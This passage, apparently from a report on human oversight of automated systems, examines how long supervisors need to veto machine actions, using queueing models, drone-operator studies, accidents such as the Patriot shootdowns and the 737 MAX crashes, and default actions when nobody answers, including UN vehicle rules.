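The figure comes partly from a queueing model of air traffic control that Schmidt published in 1978. The model used simulations to estimate how long each task took, and its average delay rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65 to 75 per cent. Cummings and Guerlain later found a similar decline in performance in an experiment with simulated Tomahawk missiles.

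Queueing explains much of Schmidt's result. In the model above, the average wait before a judgement starts is 12 seconds at 50 per cent utilisation, 28 seconds at 70 per cent and 108 seconds at 90 per cent. The supervisor in the model never gets tired or confused, so the delays come entirely from actions arriving while the supervisor is busy. The wait increases ever more steeply as utilisation rises, with no threshold at 70 per cent.

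How much delay is acceptable depends on the deadline. A controller may be able to leave a routine request for half a minute, but that delay would use up the whole veto window in many of the examples here. At 70 per cent utilisation, the supervisor in the model would fail to judge 47 per cent of actions in time, or 29 per cent if every judgement took exactly 12 seconds. A supervisor with short veto windows therefore needs a much lower limit on utilisation.

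Low utilisation doesn't guarantee good supervision either. The MIT experimenters recorded a lack of awareness when participants were not working on anything, so those lapses would lower the measured utilisation. The 70 per cent figure is a useful warning that delays are becoming serious, but a system that stays below it is not necessarily safe.

### How many machines people have managed

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared nine results from earlier experiments. The maximum number of vehicles that one person could control effectively varied from 1 to 12. This limit was around four or five when the computer helped with navigation and needed the person's consent for mission decisions. The paper associates the higher limits, 8 to 12, with management by exception.

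Their own table gives only weak support for that. The highest figure, 12, comes from the Tomahawk experiment, which they classify as management by consent for mission decisions. The missiles flew and navigated entirely by themselves and made only one-way trips. An Air Force experiment that included management by exception reached only four drones. Automating the flying may therefore have mattered more than replacing consent with a veto. The experiments also had no common measure of success and mostly relied on observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also describe a model that counts fuel use, delays and missed targets against performance. In that model, performance is best with two to four combat drones and much worse beyond about five.

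The number of actions one supervisor can watch depends heavily on the task. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), five experienced military drone operators watched for technical faults. Comparing each drone's readings with a paper checklist took five minutes, and the operators found monitoring five drones exhausting. The researchers then made the display flag abnormal readings, and later reduced each drone to a single icon that the operator could open for details. With these changes, operators could watch 15 to 17 drones.

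The number fell to 10 when the researchers added graphs for tracing the cause of a fault. Operators usually found causes in under 5 minutes, down from an average of 13, but the search took more of their attention. The same people tried each display in turn, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

In another experiment, ten experienced operators each used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the end. Watching for a warning light is much easier than understanding three unrelated video feeds, and deciding whether to veto a strike may require that kind of understanding.

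In a more recent experiment, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated automated vehicles in a suburban setting. Stewart Birrell of Coventry University said the results showed that monitoring five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the person. That is far below 15 drones, even though participants only had to watch, not intervene. Five is a useful starting point for cars in a suburb, but a supervisor who also has to judge and veto actions may manage fewer.

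Delivery companies would like one person to supervise many more drones. ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the US Federal Aviation Administration, modelled one person supervising up to 100 delivery drones in *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022). ASSURE found too little data in earlier experiments to model workload above 10 to 15 drones, so it assumed, based on research into how people search a screen, that each extra drone adds less work than the one before.

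In thousands of simulated shifts, the number of drones was among the strongest influences on workload. When a drone lost its link or collided with something, the first supervisor's workload rose only a little if they could pass the problem to a second supervisor, and more if they had to deal with it themselves. These results help identify what to test with real people, but they don't show that anyone could supervise 100 drones, because the key assumption about workload was not measured at that scale.

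### Ways to limit the load

A designer can reduce the number of actions that need the supervisor's attention. The table applies the queue model to the busiest case, four actions a minute. Without such a reduction, 61 per cent of actions in this case go unjudged.

| Limit | Not judged in time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No more than two windows open at once | 25% | Actions wait 38 seconds on average before the system announces them |
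| Only one window open at a time | 8% | Actions wait 48 seconds on average before the system announces them |
| Automation slows to two actions a minute | 22% | Half as many actions |
| Two supervisors, each with half the actions | 22% | Twice the staff |
| Two supervisors sharing one queue | 12% | Twice the staff, and they must coordinate |
| Supervisor judges similar actions in pairs, at 16 seconds a pair | 42% | One mistake can let two wrong actions through |

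Capping the number of veto windows open at once makes some actions wait before their countdowns start, but doesn't reduce the supervisor's work. A cap therefore suits a drone that can safely circle, but not a defence against an incoming missile. Allowing one open window at a time instead of two adds only 10 seconds to the average wait and cuts the share of unjudged actions by two-thirds.

Both rows assume that the supervisor can release a sound action early. If every sound action had to wait the full 30 seconds, a system that forbids overlap could announce only two a minute. But an early-release button also lets a hurried supervisor release queued actions without checking them. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a test of combat drones in which people had got used to accepting proposals automatically because the proposals were usually correct. The designers had tried up to eight drones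 per person and settled on a limit of four.

Mitchell and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilson and Russell in which a drone slowed down when its operator showed physiological signs of high workload. Participants hit more of the right targets and missed fewer chances to release a weapon. Mitchell and colleagues object that many missions have fixed time slots and can't slow down.

Response speed alone is also a flawed measure of the supervisor's pace. Someone who approves everything by reflex would seem to have time to spare, so the system would send them more actions. A better measure would include how often the supervisor catches seeded errors, which are wrong actions inserted as a test.

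**Adding supervisors.** Two supervisors do better with a shared queue than with separate ones, because neither sits idle while actions wait for the other. Sharing also has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Porat and colleagues compared three operators sharing three drones with one operator who handled all three using some extra software tools. The team missed 1 per cent of the vehicles leaving a building, against 3 per cent for the single operator. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission instead of 3.5. Four operators with four drones talked constantly and took a long time to coordinate.

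Duplicate reports are mostly a nuisance, but when two supervisors share a veto, each may assume that the other is checking an action, and it is dangerous if neither does. A shared queue should therefore assign every action to one named person. An organisation can also plan staffing around the expected load. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain*, the US aviation authority does this with a model that estimates how much time controllers spend on their tasks.

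Grouping similar actions saves time when the same evidence applies to every action in the group. If four drones are about to photograph the same road, the supervisor can check once that it is the right road. Four strikes on four buildings need four checks, even if the computer chose them all for the same reason. The supervisor should also be able to remove one action from a group, since otherwise stopping a wrong action means stopping the right ones too.

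Any of these limits can leave a supervisor with too little to do. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) warns that too little work can be as harmful to air traffic controllers as too much, and notes that errors have also occurred in low to moderate traffic.

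## What have accidents shown about human vetoes?

People have had a minute or more to stop a wrong action and still let it happen. In the best-documented accidents, people were short of time, but they also lacked the evidence that would have shown the action was wrong, and some had learned to trust the machine. Few of these cases involved a clear timed veto. In the others, the person had to approve the action, could stop it only after it had begun, or was acting on a machine's advice.

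### The Patriot's two modes

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, which is management by consent. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it, which is management by exception. In both modes, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

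John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He recounts that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and busier skies, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because people couldn't keep up. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent.

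During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, with three people killed in those two. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, lists three friendly-fire incidents because it also counts one in which an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the aircraft. Nobody died in that incident.

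### The British Tornado

At 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Some accounts date this to 23 March because it was already 02:48 in Kuwait.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply, so they fired in self-defence.

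Several things had gone wrong before the symbol appeared. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's system for answering encrypted queries had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

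The crew's training made matters worse. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at recognising false alarms.

The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds. Neither explains how the time was measured, and the two figures may count from different moments. The inquiry's figure is probably more reliable, because the investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

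Under the assumptions of the earlier illustrative calculation, nearly all judgements would finish within 60 seconds and almost none within 10. Lack of time is therefore enough to explain the accident if the crew had 10 seconds, but if they had a minute, the explanation has to include what they could see and what they had learned to do.

The crew would have had good reason to refuse only if they doubted the symbol, and they saw nothing on their screens to make them doubt it. The missing reply seemed to confirm that the object was hostile. The inquiry thought that a better picture of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. They might also have saved the Tornado by waiting, because the system would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

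The summary doesn't specify the operating mode. It describes a crew who decided and then launched, which fits management by consent, but Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the crew wrongly approved the launch or failed to veto it. US investigators found that the crew followed the rules and was not negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

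### The American F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq, killing the pilot. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, an entry that users can edit, gives the time as 00:45 local time on 3 April. The time difference probably explains why the dates differ.

Commanders had changed the procedure after the Tornado was shot down. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they wanted a second look before each shot, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This in effect replaced management by exception with management by consent, because nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready.

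Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its missile searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

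US Central Command described the launch differently. Its summary stated that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In both accounts, an order from the centre led to the launch, but they differ on whether anyone meant it to. Hawley's team had read the inquiry documents, so his version deserves weight, though he published it 14 years after the event.

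If Hawley is right, the standby rule failed because the same act served as both preparation and approval. A separate "fire" command would have prevented that confusion. The last chance to stop the shot came after launch, when the director would have had to realise that a missile was in the air, judge that its target was false and send the abort in time. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command later announced that nobody would be disciplined.

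A second battery also reported the same missile seconds after the first, and Central Command found that this made everyone involved more confident. But *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could create false missile tracks. The second report may have come from the same fault as the first, in which case it was very weak confirmation.

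Agreement between sources can mislead people even when no automation is involved. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters, so he authorised his men to shoot, and they wounded two Rangers.

### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, stopped the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This was management by consent, with the approval coming from outside the battery. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this arrangement to work. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so the rule was never tested against one. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

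The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, wanted operators to have more control over what Patriot did. It described the system's operating procedure as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In this war, there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 friendly sorties. If the system had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have raised about as many false alarms as true ones.

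Patriot can look very safe or very dangerous, depending on whether its shootdowns of friendly aircraft are compared with sorties flown or with its own engagements. It shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but 2 of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The rate per engagement better reflects the supervisor's task, because the supervisor judges only the objects that the system has already classified as threats.

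The Army also added checks to the chain of command and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and crews still moved on before they became fully proficient. In a 2006 test of new software meant to correct the problems of 2003, Hawley's team again saw frequent friendly-fire shootings and the conditions that lead to them.

Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training can prepare people for that minute but can't make up for a missing radio link. Some of the British recommendations would have removed the need for a veto. They included checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and making the cockpit warn of every kind of transponder failure.

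### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes show how dangerous it can be for engineers to assume that crews will respond faster than they do. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

In both cases, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a false reading. Flight-control software called MCAS relied on that one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software acted without warning, so the pilots had no veto window. They could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch. To stop it for good, they had to turn off the electric motor it used.

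During certification, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the fault in about one second and start correcting it within another three (some accounts mention only the three seconds). US aviation guidance supported such assumptions. But a US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that Boeing had seen evidence of a much slower response. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault and had judged the result catastrophic.

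Besides the repeated dropping of the nose, the Lion Air crew had to deal with a stall warning that shook the captain's control column for nearly the whole flight, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and heights. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. The captain countered it more than 20 times, but the crew never worked out what was moving the nose and did not switch off the motor.

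Indonesia's investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were wrong, even though they followed industry guidance. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of those assumptions had reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The test pilots therefore had an easier problem to recognise than the airline pilots did. The board recommended that manufacturers account for all the alerts a crew might face at once. A test of a veto window needs the same realism, including the radio calls and other work that compete for the supervisor's attention.

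After the first crash, Boeing and the US aviation authority had told pilots how to switch off the motor, which gave the Ethiopian crew an advantage. The first officer called for this about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, though that delay is not directly comparable with the assumed four seconds because the captain had started to correct the aircraft sooner. By the time of the call, the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the backup wheel by hand and bring the nose up. They seem to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

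Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. American investigators agreed that it was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered if they had controlled the aircraft's speed. In both accounts, switching off the automation did not undo what it had already done. When engineers calculate how long a cancellation needs to take effect, they should include the time to recover from an action that has already begun.

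### Military cases reported in 2026

In the cases that became public in 2026, AI systems supplied information or recommendations and people made the decisions. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone had a timed veto.

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) summarizes the account, which came from four anonymous sources. An analyst had prepared the report with the help of AI and wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons components. American forces then prepared to intercept the ship.

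Keating (2026) adds in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources believed the incident had "almost started a war". Mehta (2026) writes in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials found the error shortly before the planned operation.

The analyst received advice from the AI, and commanders then had to decide whether to act on the analyst's report. The commanders were one step further from the evidence than a drone supervisor looking at a camera picture. Unless the analyst stated in the report which parts came from AI and what those parts were based on, the commanders would have had little reason to check them more carefully.

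Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. He may be right, but he also notes that CNN did not explain how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. The analyst could have trusted a false answer, misread a correct one or had no time to check, and each problem would need a different remedy.

The deadliest of these cases came on the first day of the war with Iran, when an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating writes that outdated data in the targeting system probably caused the strike, but that the role of Maven, the US military's AI command-and-control software, is still in question. US forces struck about 1,000 targets that day. Maven makes recommendations, so people presumably had to approve the targets, although the public accounts don't describe who reviewed this one or for how long.

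A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer to judge each one, because many people could have worked in parallel and planners could have approved targets before the war began. To discover that a record is out of date, a reviewer needs a recent picture or a second source, not more time with the same record. Palantir, the company behind Maven, has since changed the system so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

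An earlier case from Gaza gives a better idea of how long officers spent on each decision. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected militants, although it was wrong in as many as 10 per cent of cases. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. The officers had to approve the targets, so this was management by consent.

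Witnesses at a US congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### When people did stop the machine

A different Lion Air crew had dealt with the same fault in the same aircraft the day before it crashed. The nose kept dropping on a flight from Bali to Jakarta, and an off-duty pilot was in the cockpit to help. After several minutes, the crew switched off the electric motor and flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the aircraft by hand. Their response took far longer than the four seconds Boeing had assumed.

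The crew's written report of the fault mentioned neither the shaking control column nor the switches they had used. Maintenance staff worked on other symptoms, and the next crew took off with the same bad sensor. If the second flight had also landed safely, few people outside the airline would have heard about the first.

In the most famous success, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged in 1983 that a computerised warning of American missiles was false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. Petrov did not have a veto, because the computer could only warn him. People would have made any decision to retaliate, so saying nothing was the safe choice in his position.

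Patriot units also had close calls. CBS News interviewed a reporter named Riggs, who was in a Patriot command post in 2003 when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" The system had been showing missiles that didn't exist, and the people watching the screens may have had no way of discovering the error themselves.

An outside warning may also have helped in December 2024, when the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on friendly jets over the Red Sea. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that one missile destroyed an F/A-18, whose crew ejected safely, and another missed a second jet by about 100 feet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes a radio call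 of "Stop shooting at us" and a legal officer who noticed that the display marked one supposed missile as friendly. It isn't clear whether the call or the officer's observation saved the third jet.

Accident records contain few successful vetoes because investigators usually start with wreckage or casualties. Suppose supervisors stop 95 of every 100 wrong actions. The other five may each lead to an inquiry, while the 95 leave only log entries. Someone who read every inquiry would find no successes and might conclude that vetoes never work. Military secrecy hides still more cases. Hawley knew of close calls with the Patriot missile system in 1991 only from anecdotes.

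Needless vetoes are missing from the records for the same reason. If a supervisor cancels a strike on a real enemy target, there is usually no crash to investigate. Better reporting would therefore have to cover both successful vetoes and those that turned out to be wrong.

### What one accident can prove about time

A single accident can disprove a claim that every crew will respond within a certain time, as the 737 MAX crashes did. An accident can also show that a longer window does not guarantee a correct decision. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *Machine Failing* puts the time between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire at four minutes, eight times the window in the MIT drone experiment.

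The Vincennes crew had to decide to fire, so the shootdown was not a missed veto. Several of them reported that the airliner was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. One reconstruction is that the ship's computer had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a Navy aircraft landing far away, so when the crew asked about the old number, they got information about the Navy aircraft.

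The table compares the failures for which something is known about the time.

| Accident | The person's role | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Had to approve the shot | About 4 minutes from detection to decision |
| Tornado, 2003 | Approval or veto, depending on the mode | About 1 minute in the UK inquiry, under 10 seconds in Hawley's report |
| Lion Air, 2018 | Could stop an action already under way | About 4 seconds assumed; the crew never switched off the motor |
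| Ethiopian Airlines, 2019 | Could stop an action already under way | About 4 seconds assumed; about 35 seconds to the call to switch off the motor |

Averaging these times would not give a safe veto window, because the jobs differed and the times were measured from different starting points. The table also includes only four cases in which something went wrong, so it leaves out crews who had the same time and stopped the action. An inquiry can't establish what the same people would have done with another 30 seconds, because nobody can repeat the event with only the time changed. An experiment can change only the time, but its participants will know that nobody is going to die.

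The Tornado inquiry came closest to answering that question. It found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have corrected itself, even if they had not used the time to reconsider. But they believed that a missile was about to hit them, and if they had been right, the delay could have killed them.

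## What should the system do when nobody answers?

If a wrong action would do much more harm than a delay, the system should usually wait. Proceeding makes sense when supervisors catch nearly every wrong action, or when waiting would do more harm than acting wrongly. Some machines can't wait safely, so they need a safer action to fall back on.

### Four possible defaults

Suppose the countdown to a drone's strike reaches zero and the supervisor has not responded. The designers have four main choices for what happens next:

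| Default action | What the drone does | When it works best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Fires | Delay is very harmful, or supervisors catch almost all wrong actions | A wrong strike that nobody noticed goes ahead |
| Hold | Circles until the supervisor answers | Waiting is safe and a late strike is still useful | The target escapes |
| Hold and call a second person | Circles and alerts another supervisor | Missed announcements are rare and someone else is free | The second person is busy too |
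| Fall back to something safer | Flies home with its weapon disarmed | The drone can't keep waiting | The mission fails, perhaps for no good reason |

Holding can itself be dangerous. A circling drone uses up fuel, and a car can't safely stop in a motorway lane. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested AI models as supervisors of a simulated chemical plant during 13 disturbances. In five, the plant's basic controls kept it within its limits for 48 hours, so the right response was to leave it alone. In another five, the same controls let the reactor's pressure rise until it triggered an emergency shutdown.

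The system often has options between carrying on and shutting down. Alhazmi's models could cut production by 25 or 50 per cent, lower the pressure, or "park" the plant at its lowest stable rate. A good fallback is safe whether or not the system's proposal was right, because nobody has checked that proposal.

### When holding beats proceeding

Let *q* be the chance that an action is wrong when the supervisor has not responded. Let *L* be the loss from carrying out a wrong action and *D* the loss from holding a right one. The expected loss is *qL* if the system proceeds and (1 − *q*)*D* if it holds, assuming that holding a wrong action does no harm. Holding is better when *qL* is the larger of the two, which gives the rule

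hold when *q* > *D* / (*L* + *D*)

If a wrong action is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If the two are equally bad, it is 50 per cent.

The supervisor has already cancelled some of the wrong actions, so *q* is normally lower than the share of all actions that are wrong. As before, let *p* be that share, and *h* and *f* the shares of wrong and right actions that the supervisor vetoes. Then

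*q* = *p*(1 − *h*) / (*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose 2 per cent of actions are wrong and the supervisor vetoes 1 per cent of the right ones. The table compares a supervisor who catches 90 per cent of wrong actions with one who catches 21 per cent because the veto window is shorter. The 21 per cent figure is close to the catch rate for a 15-second window in the earlier illustrative calculation.

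| Per 1,000 actions | 90% caught | 21% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions with no veto | 2 | 15.8 |
| Right actions with no veto | 970 | 970 |
| Chance that an action with no veto is wrong (*q*) | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Loss if the system proceeds | 200*D* | 1,580*D* |
| Loss if the system holds | 970*D* | 970*D* |

Switching from the longer window to the shorter one makes holding better than proceeding, even though the machine makes just as many mistakes. Holding becomes the better default when the catch rate falls below about 51 per cent. An engineer who shortens a veto window should therefore also reconsider the default action.

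But windows are often short because the action is urgent, and urgency also makes holding the action more harmful. If a wrong action is only 50 times as bad as a delay, the threshold rises to about 2 per cent, and proceeding is better even with the shorter window.

To choose a default, a commander needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a strike on friendly troops is than a delay. With the longer window, holding is better if a wrong action is more than about 485 times as bad as a delay. With the shorter window, the figure is about 61. A commander who can't say whether a wrong strike is 200 or 400 times as bad as a late one can still choose, because both estimates favor acting with the longer window and holding with the shorter one.

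### Telling approval from absence

An "approve" button separates a supervisor who has checked an action and found it sound from one who never saw it.

Suppose the supervisor above finishes judging 90 per cent of the actions and recognises every wrong one among them, which again gives a catch rate of 90 per cent. Out of 1,000 actions, the supervisor accepts about 872, vetoes 28 and doesn't finish judging the other 100, about 2 of which are wrong. If the supervisor can only cancel, the system can't distinguish these 100 from the 872 that were accepted, and the best it can do is proceed with all of them, at a loss of 200*D*.

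With an approve button, the system can carry out the 872 immediately and hold the 100. Each of the 100 has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, which is above the threshold, and holding them causes a loss of 98*D*. The button halves the loss, as long as people don't start pressing it out of habit. It also turns the arrangement into management by consent.

The real advantage may be larger. The calculation assumes that the unjudged actions are no worse than average, but difficult cases take longer to judge, so more of the unjudged actions may be wrong.

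The drone should also hold when the radio link is lost. If the announcement never reached the supervisor, the lack of a veto is no evidence that the action is sound, and the chance that it is wrong is still the full 2 per cent. A system can therefore use one default when it knows the announcement arrived and another when it doesn't.

The approve button also makes it practical to call a second person, because the system has to call one for only the 100 actions in every 1,000 that the first supervisor didn't finish, rather than for 972. If the second person also catches 90 per cent of wrong actions, and the loss from the extra wait is a fifth of the loss from holding, the total loss falls from 98*D* to about 40*D*. But a second person with other duties may catch far fewer, as Skitka's experiment with pairs suggests. The system still needs a default for when neither person answers.

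### Mistakes that come in clusters

All these calculations treat the share of wrong actions as fixed. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control*, found signs that it isn't fixed for AI agents. In records of agents at work, predictions of errors were more accurate when they used the agent's recent errors as well as the circumstances of the task. This was true both in coding sessions and in a set of test tasks where agents failed at 270 of 9,017 decisions.

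The analysis was exploratory, and the coding sessions used to check the predictions contained only 52 errors. But the idea is plausible, because an agent that misreads a file may base its next few steps on the mistake.

In the example with a 90 per cent catch rate, holding becomes the better default once about 9 per cent of actions are wrong. A system that normally proceeds might therefore need to hold for a while after a mistake, even if its long-run error rate is low.

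### A car that asks the driver to take over

Researchers on automated driving have studied the unanswered request in detail. In 2018 Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, who had co-written the ten-level scale, criticised the definition of "conditional driving automation", which is level 3 on the widely used scale from SAE International, an engineers' association. A level 3 car does all the driving but may ask the driver to take over, and the driver is expected to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan asked what happens if the driver does not respond.

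The driver may have been reading or working, and has to take in the situation quickly. At 120 km/h, a car covers 333 metres during a 10-second warning. Inagaki and Sheridan compared four kinds of request, using the general levels of automation, which are separate from SAE's levels for cars:

| Request | If the driver does not respond |
|---|---|
| Basic: take over within a set time | The automation switches off and nobody is driving |
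| Level 5: take over, after which the automation will switch off | The car keeps control and tries to reach a safe state, such as a stop |
| Level 6: take over within a set time, or refuse | The automation switches off and nobody is driving |
| Level 6.5: take over at once, as the automation is switching off | Nobody is driving |

At level 6, a driver who feels unable to take over can refuse, and the car then tries to reach a safe state. With the basic request, the same driver can only ignore it, and the automation switches off when the time runs out. Inagaki and Sheridan rank the level 5 request best, followed by level 6, the basic request and level 6.5.

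The ranking assumes that drivers respond equally often to the first three, but they might respond less if they know the car will cope without them. An invented example suggests that this would rarely change the ranking. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 point, a safe stop by the car 0.5, and a car with nobody in control −10. If 90 per cent of drivers respond, the basic request scores −0.1 and the level 5 request 0.95. Even if no driver responded to the level 5 request, it would still score 0.5.

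They also considered having the car slow down when it makes the request, which could alert the driver and give them more time. But if the machine handles emergencies better than the driver, slowing down may make things worse by encouraging more drivers to take over. Inagaki cites Air France Flight 447 as a warning. It crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected when the airspeed readings disagreed, and the pilots then mishandled the aircraft.

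SAE's 2014 scale had a level for a car that requests help and continues safely if none comes. In 2016, SAE redefined that level as a car that operates safely without requesting help. Inagaki and Sheridan want SAE either to restore the missing level or to broaden level 3 to include it.

### What the UN rules require

International vehicle rules use different defaults for different actions. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver confirms from those that the system initiates. Manoeuvres that the driver confirms follow management by consent, so if the car proposes a lane change and the driver doesn't confirm it, the car must not begin changing lanes.

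Before the system initiates a manoeuvre, it must give the driver enough notice to react, at least 3 seconds where possible. The driver can override the car by steering or braking, so this notice period is close to a timed veto. Three seconds is only slightly longer than the average take-over time in the driving studies, and much shorter than the time people needed to understand an unfamiliar traffic scene. But a driver who is already watching the road needs less time.

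The regulation therefore accepts a lack of objection only if the driver seems to be paying attention. The car may not begin a manoeuvre while it detects that the driver is disengaged or while it is warning them about it. As UNECE acknowledges, monitoring can detect where the driver is looking and whether their hands are on the wheel, but it can't directly assess whether they are concentrating on driving.

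If a driver keeps looking away at more than 10 km/h, the sequence is:

1. The car warns the driver within 5 seconds.
2. It gives a stronger warning, with sound or vibration, within another 3 seconds.
3. If the driver still doesn't respond, it starts to bring itself to a safe stop within 10 seconds of the stronger warning.

The car may therefore take up to 18 seconds to start this response, and at 120 km/h it travels 600 metres in that time. On a motorway, a car that can propose or initiate lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane before stopping, where this is possible and safe.

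Automated lane-keeping systems come under a separate rule, UN Regulation 157. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, these systems drive the car themselves on motorway-type roads. A summary of the regulation on the legal research site Lexploria says the car must be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond properly to a request to take over. Any built-in screen the driver is using for something else must also switch off as soon as the request appears. This largely answers Inagaki and Sheridan's question, because the car doesn't just give up control when the driver fails to respond.

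Regulators have been more hesitant about manoeuvres that the system initiates. The original Regulation 171 left most of the specific requirements for them blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, one amendment removed references to them to avoid misinterpretation. A separate series of amendments, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), provides for these manoeuvres.

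In January 2026, Norway objected that extending these manoeuvres and hands-off driving further might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). China asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The committee responsible still adopted the extension in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

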